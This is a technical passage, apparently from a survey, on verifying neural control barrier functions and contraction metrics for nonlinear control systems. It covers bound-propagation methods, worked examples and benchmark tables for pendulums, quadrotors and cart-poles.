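Next, the verifier multiplies the layers together, starting from the last. Each product of two bounded quantities has two McCormick lower bounds, which the verifier averages into one linear bound. For xy with x and y between 0 and 1, the two lower bounds are 0 and x + y − 1, and their average is (x + y − 1)/2. At (0, 0) the average is −0.5, while the better of the two bounds gives the exact value, 0. Vertovec and colleagues use equal weights throughout instead of tuning them for each simplex. After the last product, each entry of the gradient lies between two linear functions of the state.

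The verifier also needs linear bounds on the dynamics. It replaces f and g with their tangents at the centre of the simplex, plus a proven limit on the error, which depends on the second derivatives. Together, the tangent and error limit are called a certified Taylor bound. For the sine in a pendulum's dynamics, the error within 0.1 radians of the centre is at most 0.005, because the second derivative of sine never exceeds 1 in size. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter.

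Another round of McCormick bounds combines the gradient with the dynamics. The control term only requires comparing the two limits of each input. This gives the barrier condition a lower bound that is linear in the state, so the verifier only needs to evaluate that bound at the corners of the simplex. In four dimensions, a simplex has five corners, compared with sixteen for a box.

If the lower bound is at least zero at every corner, the condition holds on the whole simplex. An upper bound can prove that the simplex contains a violation, giving a counterexample for further training. If neither test succeeds, the verifier splits the simplex across its longest edge and tests each piece. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices because the barrier condition mixes several state variables, so cutting boxes along one variable at a time often helps little.

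They compared the method with dReal on identical tanh networks. Their computer had an older graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

| System | States | Hidden layers | Time | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2, with exponential and sine terms | 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3, with a disc and an L-shaped obstacle | 2 | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
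| Barrier 4, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| Darboux, a polynomial system | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 2D-Control, with two inputs | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | Not compared |
| Cart-Pole, with one input | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | Not compared |

Verification with linear bounds was more than 300 times faster than with dReal on the two systems where both finished. The Darboux network is far larger than any in the tests by Ren and colleagues, and its proof took less than two and a half minutes. The number of state variables was a bigger obstacle than network size. The cart-pole has four states and the aircraft has three, and their networks have the same hidden layers. The cart-pole needed 119 times as many regions as the aircraft, and its proof took 36 minutes.

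Vertovec and colleagues did not run any verifiers for ReLU networks, so the table does not show how the method compares with them. They argue a comparison would not be meaningful because their networks use tanh. But their code also accepts ReLU networks, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues had already used the aircraft system, so a test on a shared ReLU network looks feasible.

The verifier certified 100% of the state space for every system, meaning that the either/or statement holds at every state. This figure does not measure the size of the safe set, since a network that outputs −1 everywhere would also score 100%. However, Vertovec and colleagues report a larger safe set for Darboux than the 2023 ReLU method found.

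The cart-pole result also depends on the value of h at the edges of the checked box. The allowed region limits only the cart's position, to within 2 m of the centre, so the formula requires h < 0 only beyond that, not where the pole's angle reaches the box's limit of 30 degrees. Unless h is negative there too, the pole could fall past 30 degrees and the state could leave the region the proof covers.

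### Tighter slopes for tanh networks

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, called LightCROWN. It bounds the slope of each tanh unit with two constants instead of two lines, but computes those constants exactly. The slope is highest at y = 0 and falls on both sides, so its minimum over an interval is at an end point, and its maximum is at zero if the interval contains zero and at the other end point if not. The paper compares LightCROWN with an older method, CROWN, which derives its slope ranges from linear bounds on the units' outputs.

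Both methods check only the boxes that cover the edge of the safe set. The table gives the percentage of boxes proved with α = 0. In adversarial training, the network also trained on states that a gradient search had moved in the worst direction.

| System | States | Training | CROWN | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Regular | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Adversarial | 99.2% | 99.3% |
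| Dubins car | 3 | Regular | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Dubins car | 3 | Adversarial | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Regular | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Adversarial | 37.5% | 92.8% |

Adversarial training raised the proved share for all three systems with LightCROWN, but lowered it for the car and the quadrotor with CROWN. A better-trained barrier can therefore be harder to verify if the bounds are loose. On the adversarially trained quadrotor network, LightCROWN took 903 seconds and CROWN took 1,503.

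None of these barriers has a complete proof, because the state might escape through even a single unproven box. The program labels a barrier unsafe when it can't prove or disprove the barrier condition in a box after a set number of splits, but the barrier may still be valid there.

A larger α makes the check harder because the boxes extend slightly past the edge to states with h < 0, where the condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least −αh. Exactly on the edge, where h = 0, α has no effect. With α = 0.5, the proved share for the adversarially trained quadrotor network falls from 92.8% to 44.7%.

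Another weakness is that the program can miss parts of the edge. It divides the state space into a grid and checks only the cells where h is positive at some corners and negative at others, so it skips any cell that the edge enters and leaves without separating the corners. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume that h is roughly monotonic within small cells, which would rule this out. But the quadrotor's grid has only six cells per state variable, so the cells are not small. The procedure comes from Hu and colleagues, so their proofs need the same assumption.

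Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe LightCROWN as simpler than the McCormick approach of Vertovec and colleagues, which has extra parameters to choose. They did not compare the two in their experiments. On a single unit, two lines are at least as tight as a constant range, but LightCROWN avoids the looseness that McCormick bounds add at each layer. Testing both methods on the same networks would show which effect is larger.

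## How does a contraction metric show that trajectories converge?

A contraction proof considers two trajectories of the same closed-loop system that start very close together. If the gap between every such pair shrinks, trajectories that start far apart also converge, because a chain of closely spaced trajectories connects them.

### The gap between two neighbours

Let the closed loop be dx/dt = F(x), with one trajectory at x and its neighbour at x + δ. For a tiny δ, the neighbour's velocity is F(x) + J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. Subtracting the velocity at x leaves

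dδ/dt = J(x)δ.

This equation is linear in δ even when F is nonlinear, so engineers can apply methods for linear systems to it. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) lists this among the theory's advantages.

The ordinary length of δ may grow for a while even if the gap eventually vanishes. A contraction metric measures the gap differently, with a symmetric positive definite matrix M(x) that varies with the state. The squared length of the gap becomes δᵀM(x)δ, and by the product rule it changes at the rate

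δᵀ(Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ)δ,

where Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the trajectory. M is a contraction metric with rate λ > 0 if, at every state of the region,

Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2λM.

This matrix inequality means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. The squared length then decays at least as fast as e^(−2λt), so the length decays at least as fast as e^(−λt).

To turn this into a statement about ordinary distance, the engineer needs two positive numbers a and b with aI ≤ M(x) ≤ bI throughout the region, where I is the identity matrix. The measured length of a gap then lies between √a and √b times its ordinary length, so

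‖δ(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a) e^(−λt) ‖δ(0)‖.

The overshoot factor √(b/a) limits how much the gap between two trajectories can grow before it shrinks. With a = 1 and b = 100, the factor is 10, so the bound falls below the starting gap only after time 2.3/λ.

When two trajectories start far apart, we can join their starting states with a curve and let every point on it move with the system. Each small piece of the curve shrinks at rate λ in the metric, so the whole curve does too. The distance between the trajectories is at most the curve's length, so it obeys the same bound, with the curve's initial length replacing ‖δ(0)‖.

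Tsukamoto and colleagues also give the converse. If all trajectories of a system converge to each other exponentially, a contraction metric exists, although it may depend on time as well as on the state.

### Two metrics for the running example

For dx/dt = −x + x³, the Jacobian is −1 + 3x². With the constant metric M = 1, the condition becomes 1 − 3x² ≥ λ. A positive λ can satisfy this only if |x| is below 1/√3, about 0.577. Any other constant metric gives the same limit, because M cancels from both sides.

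The Lyapunov function V = x² shows convergence on the whole interval from −1 to 1, even where neighbouring trajectories move apart. At x = 0.7, for example, the distance to the target shrinks at a rate of 0.51, but the gap between two neighbours grows at a rate of 0.47 because the one nearer the target moves faster.

A metric that varies with the state can cover the whole interval. Take M = (1 − x²)^(−3). Along the dynamics,

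Ṁ = 6x(1 − x²)^(−4) · (−x)(1 − x²) = −6x²M,

and 2JM = (−2 + 6x²)M. The terms in x² cancel and the sum is −2M, so the contraction rate is exactly 1 at every state in (−1, 1).

The cancellation comes from a change of coordinates. If z = x/√(1 − x²), then dz/dt = −z, so the system is linear in z and every gap shrinks at rate 1. The derivative of z with respect to x is (1 − x²)^(−3/2), which is √M, so measuring a small gap in x with M gives its length in z. In higher dimensions, metrics are more general than coordinate changes, because a metric doesn't have to come from a change of coordinates for the whole space.

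M goes to infinity at −1 and 1, so no single b bounds it on the whole interval. The table gives the rate and the overshoot factor on smaller intervals.

| Interval | Rate, M = 1 | Overshoot factor, M = 1 | Rate, varying M | Overshoot factor, varying M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 from the target | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Up to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Up to 0.9 | none | none | 1 | 12.1 |
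| Up to 0.99 | none | none | 1 | 356 |

On the interval up to 0.9, M ranges from 1 to about 146, which gives the factor of 12. Some of the growth this factor allows does occur. Trajectories from 0.90 and 0.89 start 0.01 apart and are 0.022 apart after about one unit of time, when the bound allows 0.043. By time 5 the gap is below 0.0008 and still shrinking.

### Convergence to a moving reference

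A moving reference has to be a trajectory of the closed loop, and a command can make it one. Adding a command v(t) to the example's controller, so that u = −x + v(t), gives

dx/dt = −x + x³ + v(t).

The command v does not change the Jacobian, so M = 1 still gives a rate of 0.25 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. As long as v stays between −0.375 and 0.375, no trajectory can leave that interval, so all trajectories that start there converge to one common motion, even if v varies. The Lyapunov function for v = 0 proves convergence to 0 only when there is no command.

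The varying metric works less well under a command v, because M changes with x and so Ṁ depends on v. At x = 0.9, the contraction inequality fails once v exceeds about 0.07. A metric for tracking must therefore satisfy the inequality over the range of commands as well as the range of states.

Tsukamoto and colleagues illustrate the difference from Lyapunov theory with the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −x² − y. The function V = x² + y² satisfies dV/dt = −2V everywhere, so every trajectory converges to the origin. The constant metric M = I does not show contraction at (0, 2), where a small horizontal gap between trajectories grows by 36% before it starts to shrink. A state-dependent metric may still work.

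Their other example, dx/dt = −x + e^t, has no equilibrium. Every solution grows without limit, yet the gap between any two solutions shrinks as e^(−t). If a contracting system does not depend on time, its trajectories do converge to a single equilibrium.

Sometimes only convergence to one known trajectory matters. Partial contraction proves this with an auxiliary system that has both the actual trajectory and the reference among its solutions. For the running example, a suitable choice is

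dq/dt = −(1 − x(t)²)q,

where x(t) is the actual trajectory, treated as a known signal. Both q = x(t) and q = 0 solve this equation, and gaps in q shrink at the rate 1 − x². The constant metric M = 1 now works for every |x| < 1, but it proves only convergence to 0 and leaves open how the gap between two other trajectories behaves. Tsukamoto and colleagues apply the same device to robot arms, where the arm's inertia matrix serves as the metric.

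### The path must stay in the region

The contraction inequality shows that two trajectories converge only if they, and a path between them, stay in the region where it has been checked. Reversing time in the running example gives dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable rest points at −1 and 1. With M = 1, the inequality holds wherever |x| ≥ 0.6, at a rate of 0.08. Trajectories that start in this region never leave it, but one resting at −1 and another resting at 1 stay two units apart. The inequality doesn't guarantee that they converge because every path between them crosses the interval around 0, where nearby trajectories move apart.

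Satisfying the inequality on a region does not guarantee that trajectories stay there either. With M = I, the spiral system dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −4x − y satisfies JᵀM + MJ = −2M, so it contracts at rate 1 everywhere, yet some trajectories leave the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. If an engineer has checked the inequality only on the square, the proof no longer applies once the state leaves it. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (2026) therefore lists forward invariance as a separate assumption.

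Preciado points out that keeping the two trajectories in a box is not enough in general, since the points between them may leave it. The whole curve of moving points must stay inside. A convex forward invariant region guarantees this, because it contains the straight line between any two starting states and keeps every point on that line inside as it moves.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a different sufficient condition, that the two trajectories and the shortest path between their current positions, as measured by M, stay inside the region. If the metric is constant, this path is a straight line, so in a box, which is convex, it is enough that the two trajectories stay inside. If the metric varies, the path can leave the box even when both trajectories stay inside.

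The region does not have to be convex. *Global entrainment of transcriptional systems to periodic inputs* (2009) shows that trajectories still converge if any two states can be joined by a curve inside the region that is at most K times as long as the straight line between them. In an L-shaped room, K is about 1.41 because the longest detour, relative to the straight line, is around the inner corner. A region that surrounds a pillar cannot be both contracting and forward invariant, because a loop of starting states around the pillar would have to shrink towards a single point without crossing the pillar, which is impossible.

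One known trajectory can supply the invariant region. *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory* (Jouffroy and Fossen, 2010) restates a result from Lohmiller and Slotine's 1998 theory about the ball of all states within a fixed distance of a known trajectory, measured by the metric. If this ball stays in the contraction region as it moves with the known trajectory, every trajectory that starts in the ball stays in it and converges to the known trajectory. For the spiral, with the origin as the known trajectory, the largest such ball in the square is the disc of radius 1, which the Lyapunov function V = x² + y² also certifies.

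In discrete time, Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2025) get the invariant set from a Lyapunov function and certify the set before they look for a metric on it.

### Choosing the controller and the metric together

So far the controller has been fixed. For a control-affine system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, two neighbours can also receive slightly different inputs, and the gap then obeys

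dδ/dt = Aδ + g(x)δu,

where δu is the difference between the inputs and A contains the derivatives of f and g with respect to the state. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, look for a metric under which a suitable δu can always shrink the gap. When δᵀMg = 0, the extra input has no immediate effect on the gap's length. In those directions the gap must shrink without help:

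if δᵀMg = 0 and δ ≠ 0, then δᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δ < 0.

A uniformly bounded M that satisfies this at every state and for every input is a control contraction metric. One of their examples is dx/dt = −x − x³ + y², dy/dt = u, with M = I. The input acts only on y, so the condition concerns gaps purely in x. These shrink without control at a rate of 1 + 3x², which is at least 1. The controller has to handle gaps with a y component.

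The aim is to stabilize every trajectory the system can follow, which is much more than stabilizing one point. Manchester and Slotine show this with

dx/dt = −2x + x² − y² + u, dy/dt = −6y + 2xy.

The feedback u = −x² − y² brings every state to the origin, and the Lyapunov function V = x² + y² proves this. With u = 0, the system also has an equilibrium at (3, √3). No controller can bring a state with y = 0 to that point, because y then stays 0 for every input. The system therefore has no control contraction metric, even though it has a Lyapunov function for the origin.

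The original theorem needed a correction. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) gives the counterexample dx/dt = −x + x²u with M = 1. It satisfies the condition above because the input loses its effect only at x = 0, where gaps shrink without it. The system can rest at x = 1 with u = 1, but a state at x = 0 stays there whatever the input, so it never converges to x = 1. Near x = 0, the controller's ability to shrink gaps vanishes much faster than the stretching that a large input causes. The amended theorem excludes such cases with an extra condition, which holds automatically if the input matrix g has the same full rank at every state.

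It also holds under stricter conditions that Manchester and Slotine had already stated, which prevent the size of the input from affecting the length of a gap. If each input drives its own state variable directly, as in dy/dt = u, these conditions require that the metric not depend on those variables. Otherwise the input can affect the length of a gap, as the command v(t) did with the varying metric in the running example.

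### A convex search

An engineer who looks for M and a gain K(x), with δu = Kδ, faces an inequality that contains the product MgK of two unknowns. Averaging two valid pairs can give an invalid one, and a numerical search can get stuck. Manchester and Slotine avoid this by searching for W = M⁻¹ and Y = KW instead. The condition becomes

−Ẇ + AW + WAᵀ + gY + Yᵀgᵀ + 2λW < 0,

which is linear in W and Y, so the average of two solutions is also a solution and the problem is convex. Control Lyapunov functions, for which some input always produces a decrease, lack this property. For a nonlinear system the set of them may even fall into disconnected pieces.

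The search is still infinite-dimensional because W and Y are functions, and the inequality must hold at every state. In practice, one restricts W and Y to polynomials and checks the inequality by sum-of-squares programming or on a grid. If the system has no input left to choose, the inequality is already linear in M, and *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* describes a sum-of-squares search for that case.

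Manchester and Slotine tested their method on an unstable polynomial system with three states. They required the new controller to match the best linear controller near the target, a condition that is easy to add to a convex search. The computation took about 0.4 seconds on a desktop computer. In simulation, the two controllers behaved almost identically from the state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). From (9, 9, 9), the linear controller diverged after about two seconds, while the new one converged. The metric had no uniform bounds over the whole space, so no single overshoot factor covers all starting states.

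### Computing the input while the system runs

The search gives a differential controller, a rule for the difference in input δu between neighbouring trajectories. To get an actual input, the program starts from the reference input u* and adds up these differences along a path from the reference state x* to the current state x.

In the running example before the controller is chosen, dx/dt = x³ + u, the metric M = 1 works everywhere, since the input acts on the only state. The rule δu = −(3x² + 1)δ gives dδ/dt = −δ. Adding it up from x* to x gives

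u = u* − (x³ − x*³) − (x − x*).

Substituting this into the dynamics shows that x − x* shrinks at rate 1 from any starting state, for any reference. Under the earlier controller, u = −x, trajectories converged only if they started between −1 and 1. The improvement depends on unlimited inputs, which the theory assumes. For example, at x = 10 with the target at rest at 0, the formula requires u = −1,010.

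With a constant metric, the path is a straight line and the sum often has a formula. With a varying metric, the program has to find the shortest path at each control step, and that path bends away from areas where M is large. Manchester and Slotine argue that this optimisation is generally easier than nonlinear model predictive control, because it has fewer unknowns and the path does not have to obey the system's dynamics.

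At some states, two paths may both be shortest, and the input can jump there. These states have zero total volume, but a trajectory could still cross them. Manchester and Slotine therefore also give a version that computes the shortest path only at chosen sample times and applies a precomputed input in between. Under this version, trajectories converge at the same rate for any choice of sample times.

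The path's squared length is also a control Lyapunov function for every reference, and requiring it to fall at rate 2λ puts a single linear constraint on the input. Another controller can therefore choose the smallest input that meets this constraint by solving the same kind of quadratic program as a safety filter. It must still find the shortest path first, which the explicit tracking controller of Harapanahalli and colleagues does not need to do.

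## How are neural contraction metrics trained and verified?

A neural network can represent a metric M(x) without the polynomial form that sum-of-squares programming needs, but the resulting inequality is harder to prove than a Lyapunov or barrier condition. In

Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2λM,

The entries of M are the outputs of one network, Ṁ contains that network's derivatives, and J contains the derivatives of the controller. The inequality involves products of these quantities and constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix, which a verifier can't determine by checking the entries one at a time.

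The requirement that M be positive definite is easier to meet. Most researchers set M = RᵀR + μI, where a network outputs R and μ is a small positive number. Every eigenvalue of M is then at least μ, whatever the weights are. In a survey example, Dawson and colleagues instead use M = A + Aᵀ, which is symmetric but can have negative eigenvalues. They trained this metric alongside a controller that imitates a slow planner. The error measured by M fell exponentially while the controller followed a new reference, but this is evidence about only that trajectory.

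### Fitting a network to solved metrics

Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control*, kept the convex search for a metric and used a network only to reproduce its results. They first computed sample trajectories, then solved a convex problem for the metric M at every time step along each one, replacing the metric's rate of change with the difference between consecutive steps. They chose the valid metric with the smallest ratio b/a between the upper and lower bounds on M, because a smaller ratio gives a tighter bound on how far a bounded disturbance can push the system off its path.

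A recurrent network then learns to output the solved metric M for each state. It outputs a triangular factor of M, which has 21 entries instead of 36 for a six-dimensional state. At run time, the controller evaluates the network once per step and does no optimisation.

One test was to estimate the state of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, from noisy measurements of one of them. The initial estimate was about 151 units off, and the disturbances were 20 times as strong as those assumed when solving for the metrics. The network's error stayed below the theoretical bound and below the error of an extended Kalman filter, the usual method for such problems.

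The other test was a simulated spacecraft with six states and eight thrusters, flying between six round obstacles. The theory gave a tube of radius 0.45 around the planned path, and the planner kept this tube clear of the obstacles. Under disturbances, the spacecraft stayed in the tube when controlled by the network or by the full optimisation, but left it when controlled by a standard linear controller. All three used about the same control effort.

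The convex program enforces the inequality only at the sampled steps. The network fits those solutions with a small average error, but the inequality also contains the derivative of M, which can have a large error even when the error in M is small. The evidence that the network satisfies the inequality is therefore the quality of the fit and the simulations.

### Training the metric and the controller together

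Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, trained a metric and a tracking controller at the same time. Each training sample is a random triple of a current state x, a reference state x* and a reference input u*, so training never has to run the system. The controller has the form

u = w₂ tanh(w₁(x − x*)) + u*,

where two networks compute the matrices w₁ and w₂ from x and x*. When x = x*, the first term vanishes and the output is u*, so the reference is always a trajectory of the closed loop. If the contraction inequality holds, the other trajectories converge to it.

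The main loss penalises violations of the inequality. It gave poor results alone, so Sun and colleagues added two penalties from the theory of control contraction metrics. One pushes gaps to shrink on their own in the directions the inputs cannot affect. The other discourages the size of the input from changing the length of those gaps. A third penalty limits b/a, and so the overshoot.

They compared the result with a sum-of-squares metric, model predictive control, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO controller had the same form but was trained with a reward for staying close to the reference and had no certificate. The table gives the 95th percentile of the total tracking error, which is the area under the error curve divided by the starting error.

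| System | States | Inputs | Learned metric and controller | Sum-of-squares metric | Predictive control | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 2 | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| Quadrotor | 9 | 3 | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| Drone near the ground | 6 | 3 | 0.588 | Not applicable | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 4 | 1 | 0.704 | Not applicable | Failed | 1.408 |

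The sum-of-squares method cannot handle the drone near the ground, because a neural network models the air flow in its dynamics. It also cannot handle the Segway, because of the way the input enters the equations. PPO's error was close to the learned controller's on the aircraft but about twice as large on the quadrotor and the Segway. The learned controller and PPO took about 0.4 milliseconds per step. The sum-of-squares controller took 3 to 13 milliseconds because it has to find a shortest path at each step, and predictive control took 2 to 3.5 seconds.

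The networks were too large for SMT solvers, so Sun and colleagues offer two other guarantees. One comes from checking the inequality at grid points with a margin based on Lipschitz constants. The inequality has to hold for every combination of state, reference state and reference input. For the quadrotor, these have 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 dimensions, so a grid with ten values per dimension would have 10²¹ points. They acknowledge that the method usually needs a huge number of samples because the estimated Lipschitz constants are too high.

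The other guarantee is statistical. Sun and colleagues simulate many random runs and take the 95th percentile of the error, so a new run drawn in the same way has about a 5% chance of doing worse. The guarantee doesn't limit how large the error can be in the worst runs, and it covers only references like those tested, which were random mixtures of sine waves. It also doesn't use the metric, so it would hold equally for a controller trained with PPO. The simulated trajectories converged even when the inequality failed at some states, so in these experiments the metric helped with training but didn't prove convergence.

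### Determinants and SMT solvers

In *Computation and Formal Verification of Neural Network Contraction Metrics* (2024), Fitzsimmons and Liu trained metrics for systems with no free control inputs, then used an SMT solver to prove that the finished networks were valid. Because the solver works with scalar inequalities, they used Sylvester's criterion to replace each matrix inequality with conditions on determinants.

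Li and colleagues object that the criterion requires all 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors, the determinants of the submatrices that keep the same rows and columns. There are three for two states and 1,023 for ten. A strict inequality needs only n of them, but the largest is still the determinant of the whole matrix. For ten states, that determinant has 3.6 million terms when written out, and every entry in the matrix contains network outputs and derivatives.

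### Comparing pairs of states

In their 2025 work on discrete-time systems, Li and colleagues avoid both the matrix inequality and the Jacobian. Let f(x) be the next state after x. They look for a metric M and a factor ρ below 1 such that

(f(x) − f(y))ᵀ M(f(x)) (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ ρ² (x − y)ᵀ M(x) (x − y)

for every state x in a forward invariant set and every y in that set within a small distance ε of x. The left side is the squared gap after one step, and the right side is ρ² times the squared gap before it. As in continuous time, a path between two distant states then shrinks piece by piece.

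The running example shows that this test agrees with the earlier one. With time steps of 0.05, dx/dt = −x + x³ becomes f(x) = x + 0.05(−x + x³). With M = 1, the new gap divided by the old one is

0.95 + 0.05(x² + xy + y²).

For nearby points this is about 0.95 + 0.15x², which is below 1 when |x| is below 0.577. The Jacobian gave the same limit in continuous time. The pair test only requires f to be continuous, so it also applies to controllers with ReLU units, which have no derivative at their kinks.

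The condition is an ordinary inequality in x and the difference y − x, so α,β-CROWN can check it directly. Counterexample-guided training starts at a tenth of the Lyapunov threshold and raises it in ten steps. Li and colleagues advise against penalizing the network's weights strongly, because this pushes the metric towards Euclidean distance, and the contraction condition is much stricter in that distance.

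The learned metric was compared with a constant one on four systems with two states each. The shares in the table are fractions of the region of attraction that a Lyapunov function had already certified.

| System | Learned metric | Constant metric | Verification time for the learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
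| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | None | 5.8 hours |

Li and colleagues describe the pendulum as the first nonlinear system with a neural state-feedback controller to have a certified contraction region. Its controller and Lyapunov function are both neural networks, which helps explain why its proof took at least 70 times as long as any of the others. Because this region is forward invariant, the certificate proves that trajectories starting in it converge to each other. The proof applies to a discrete-time model with a step of 0.05, not to the continuous pendulum.

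The constant metric was a weak baseline because Li and colleagues took its matrix from a quadratic Lyapunov function and did not search for the constant matrix that certifies the largest contraction region.

### Bounding the matrix entry by entry

In continuous time the derivatives remain, and a verifier has to bound them. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, uses interval arithmetic throughout. A network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and the slopes of its units. Davydov uses softplus units, log(1 + eʸ), whose slope rises steadily with y. If y lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so the range of each unit's input gives the range of its slope at once. Multiplying the layers together gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. Further interval products give a range for every entry of

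A = Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM,

which must have no positive eigenvalue.

To bound the eigenvalues of A using these ranges, Davydov builds one constant matrix G for the box. Each diagonal entry of G is the upper limit of the corresponding entry of A, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value the corresponding entry of A can take. For any vector v, vᵀAv is at most |v|ᵀG|v|, where |v| is the entrywise absolute value of v. So if G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does A at any state in the box.

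For example, suppose both diagonal entries of A lie between −3 and −2 and the off-diagonal entry lies between −1 and 0.5. Then G has −2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the box passes. G is a Metzler matrix, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are all nonnegative.

This test is less strict than an older one based on Gershgorin's theorem, which requires each diagonal entry to outweigh the rest of its row. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −5) fails the Gershgorin test in its first row, but both its eigenvalues are negative. The newer test still ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so it can fail even when the entries are known exactly, as Harapanahalli and colleagues point out. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with −1 in every position has no positive eigenvalue, but its G has −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which gives an eigenvalue of 1.

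Davydov divides the region into boxes and trains on the sum of the positive eigenvalues of all the matrices G. When this loss reaches zero, the inequality holds on the whole region, so no separate verifier is needed. Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, starting with 256 boxes on a region of ±1.8 degrees and ±0.05 radians per second and widening the region each time the loss reached zero. After 20,000 epochs the region was ±160 degrees and ±5.33 radians per second.

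The motor in this test can produce four times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so it can hold the pendulum at any angle. A weaker motor would make the problem harder. The rectangle is also not forward invariant, since a pendulum at 160 degrees that is turning outwards leaves it immediately. The result therefore covers pairs of trajectories only while the path between them stays inside the rectangle.

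The derivation also sets λ to zero for simplicity, so the inequality proves that gaps between trajectories never grow, not that they shrink. If the largest eigenvalue of every G is at most −η for some positive η, then gaps shrink at a rate of at least η/(2b), by a formula that Preciado proves. The loss penalizes only positive eigenvalues, so it does not ensure such a margin. Davydov notes that the same method works for a positive λ.

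### Keeping shared factors together

Harapanahalli and colleagues, a team that includes Davydov, reduced two sources of looseness in this approach. The first is the dependency problem. With a single state and M = Θ², the quantity that has to be at most zero is

2ΘΘ̇ + 2Θ²J + 2λΘ².

Suppose that over a box Θ lies in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with λ = 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the three terms by [−4, −1.5], [−2, 2] and [0.25, 1]. Their sum lies in [−5.75, 1.5], and the box fails because the upper bound is positive.

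The same expression can be written as

2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + λ)).

Now J + λ lies in [−0.5, 1.5], and so does Θ(J + λ). Adding Θ̇ gives [−2.5, 0], and multiplying by 2Θ gives [−5, 0], so the box passes. The second form adds Θ̇ to Θ(J + λ) before the last multiplication, so Θ appears in fewer places where the interval calculation can use inconsistent values for it.

With more than one state, and M = ΘᵀΘ, the corresponding matrix is

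G = Θᵀ[Θ̇ + Θ(J + λI)].

This G is not symmetric, but G + Gᵀ equals the symmetric matrix in the usual inequality, so bounding G loses nothing. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound each entry's range using linear bounds instead of plain intervals.

The second source of looseness was the Metzler test. Given a range for each entry, the largest possible eigenvalue of the symmetric part occurs at a corner, where every entry is at one end of its range. A 10 × 10 matrix has 100 entries and therefore more than 10³⁰ corners. A theorem by Jiří Rohn shows that only 2ⁿ corners need to be checked for an n × n matrix, which is 1,024 for ten states.

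The reason is similar to Davydov's argument. Each entry of G is a centre plus or minus a radius. For a given vector v, the worst choice adds each radius with the sign that makes its contribution to vᵀGv positive. This choice depends only on the signs of v's entries, which have 2ⁿ possible patterns. Unlike the Metzler test, this method keeps the signs of the centres, so it accepts the 3 × 3 matrix of −1s. The result is exact for the given ranges, although the ranges may still be too wide.

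### A tracking controller for a quadrotor

The main test used a quadrotor with ten states: position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The controller sets the rates at which the thrust and the angles change. The training loss combines the result of the corner checks with a limit on the size of the metric M. A loss of zero on every box is a proof.

The program enlarged the region in 100 steps. The final region allows positions up to 10 m from the centre and speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. Thrust can be up to a third above or below the level required to hover. Training took 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation, on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

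Each step needed only 100 boxes, all made by dividing the ranges of roll and pitch. This was probably enough because the model's equations are nonlinear in only three of the ten states (thrust, roll and pitch). A quadrotor model that includes rotational dynamics would be nonlinear in more states.

The learned network π is a controller for one fixed closed loop. To follow a reference state x′ with reference input u′, Harapanahalli and colleagues use

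u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′.

This needs two evaluations of the network per step and no search for a shortest path. When x = x′, the output is u′, so the reference is a trajectory of the closed loop. In the running example with π(x) = −x, the formula gives u = u′ − (x − x′), which pulls the state towards the reference.

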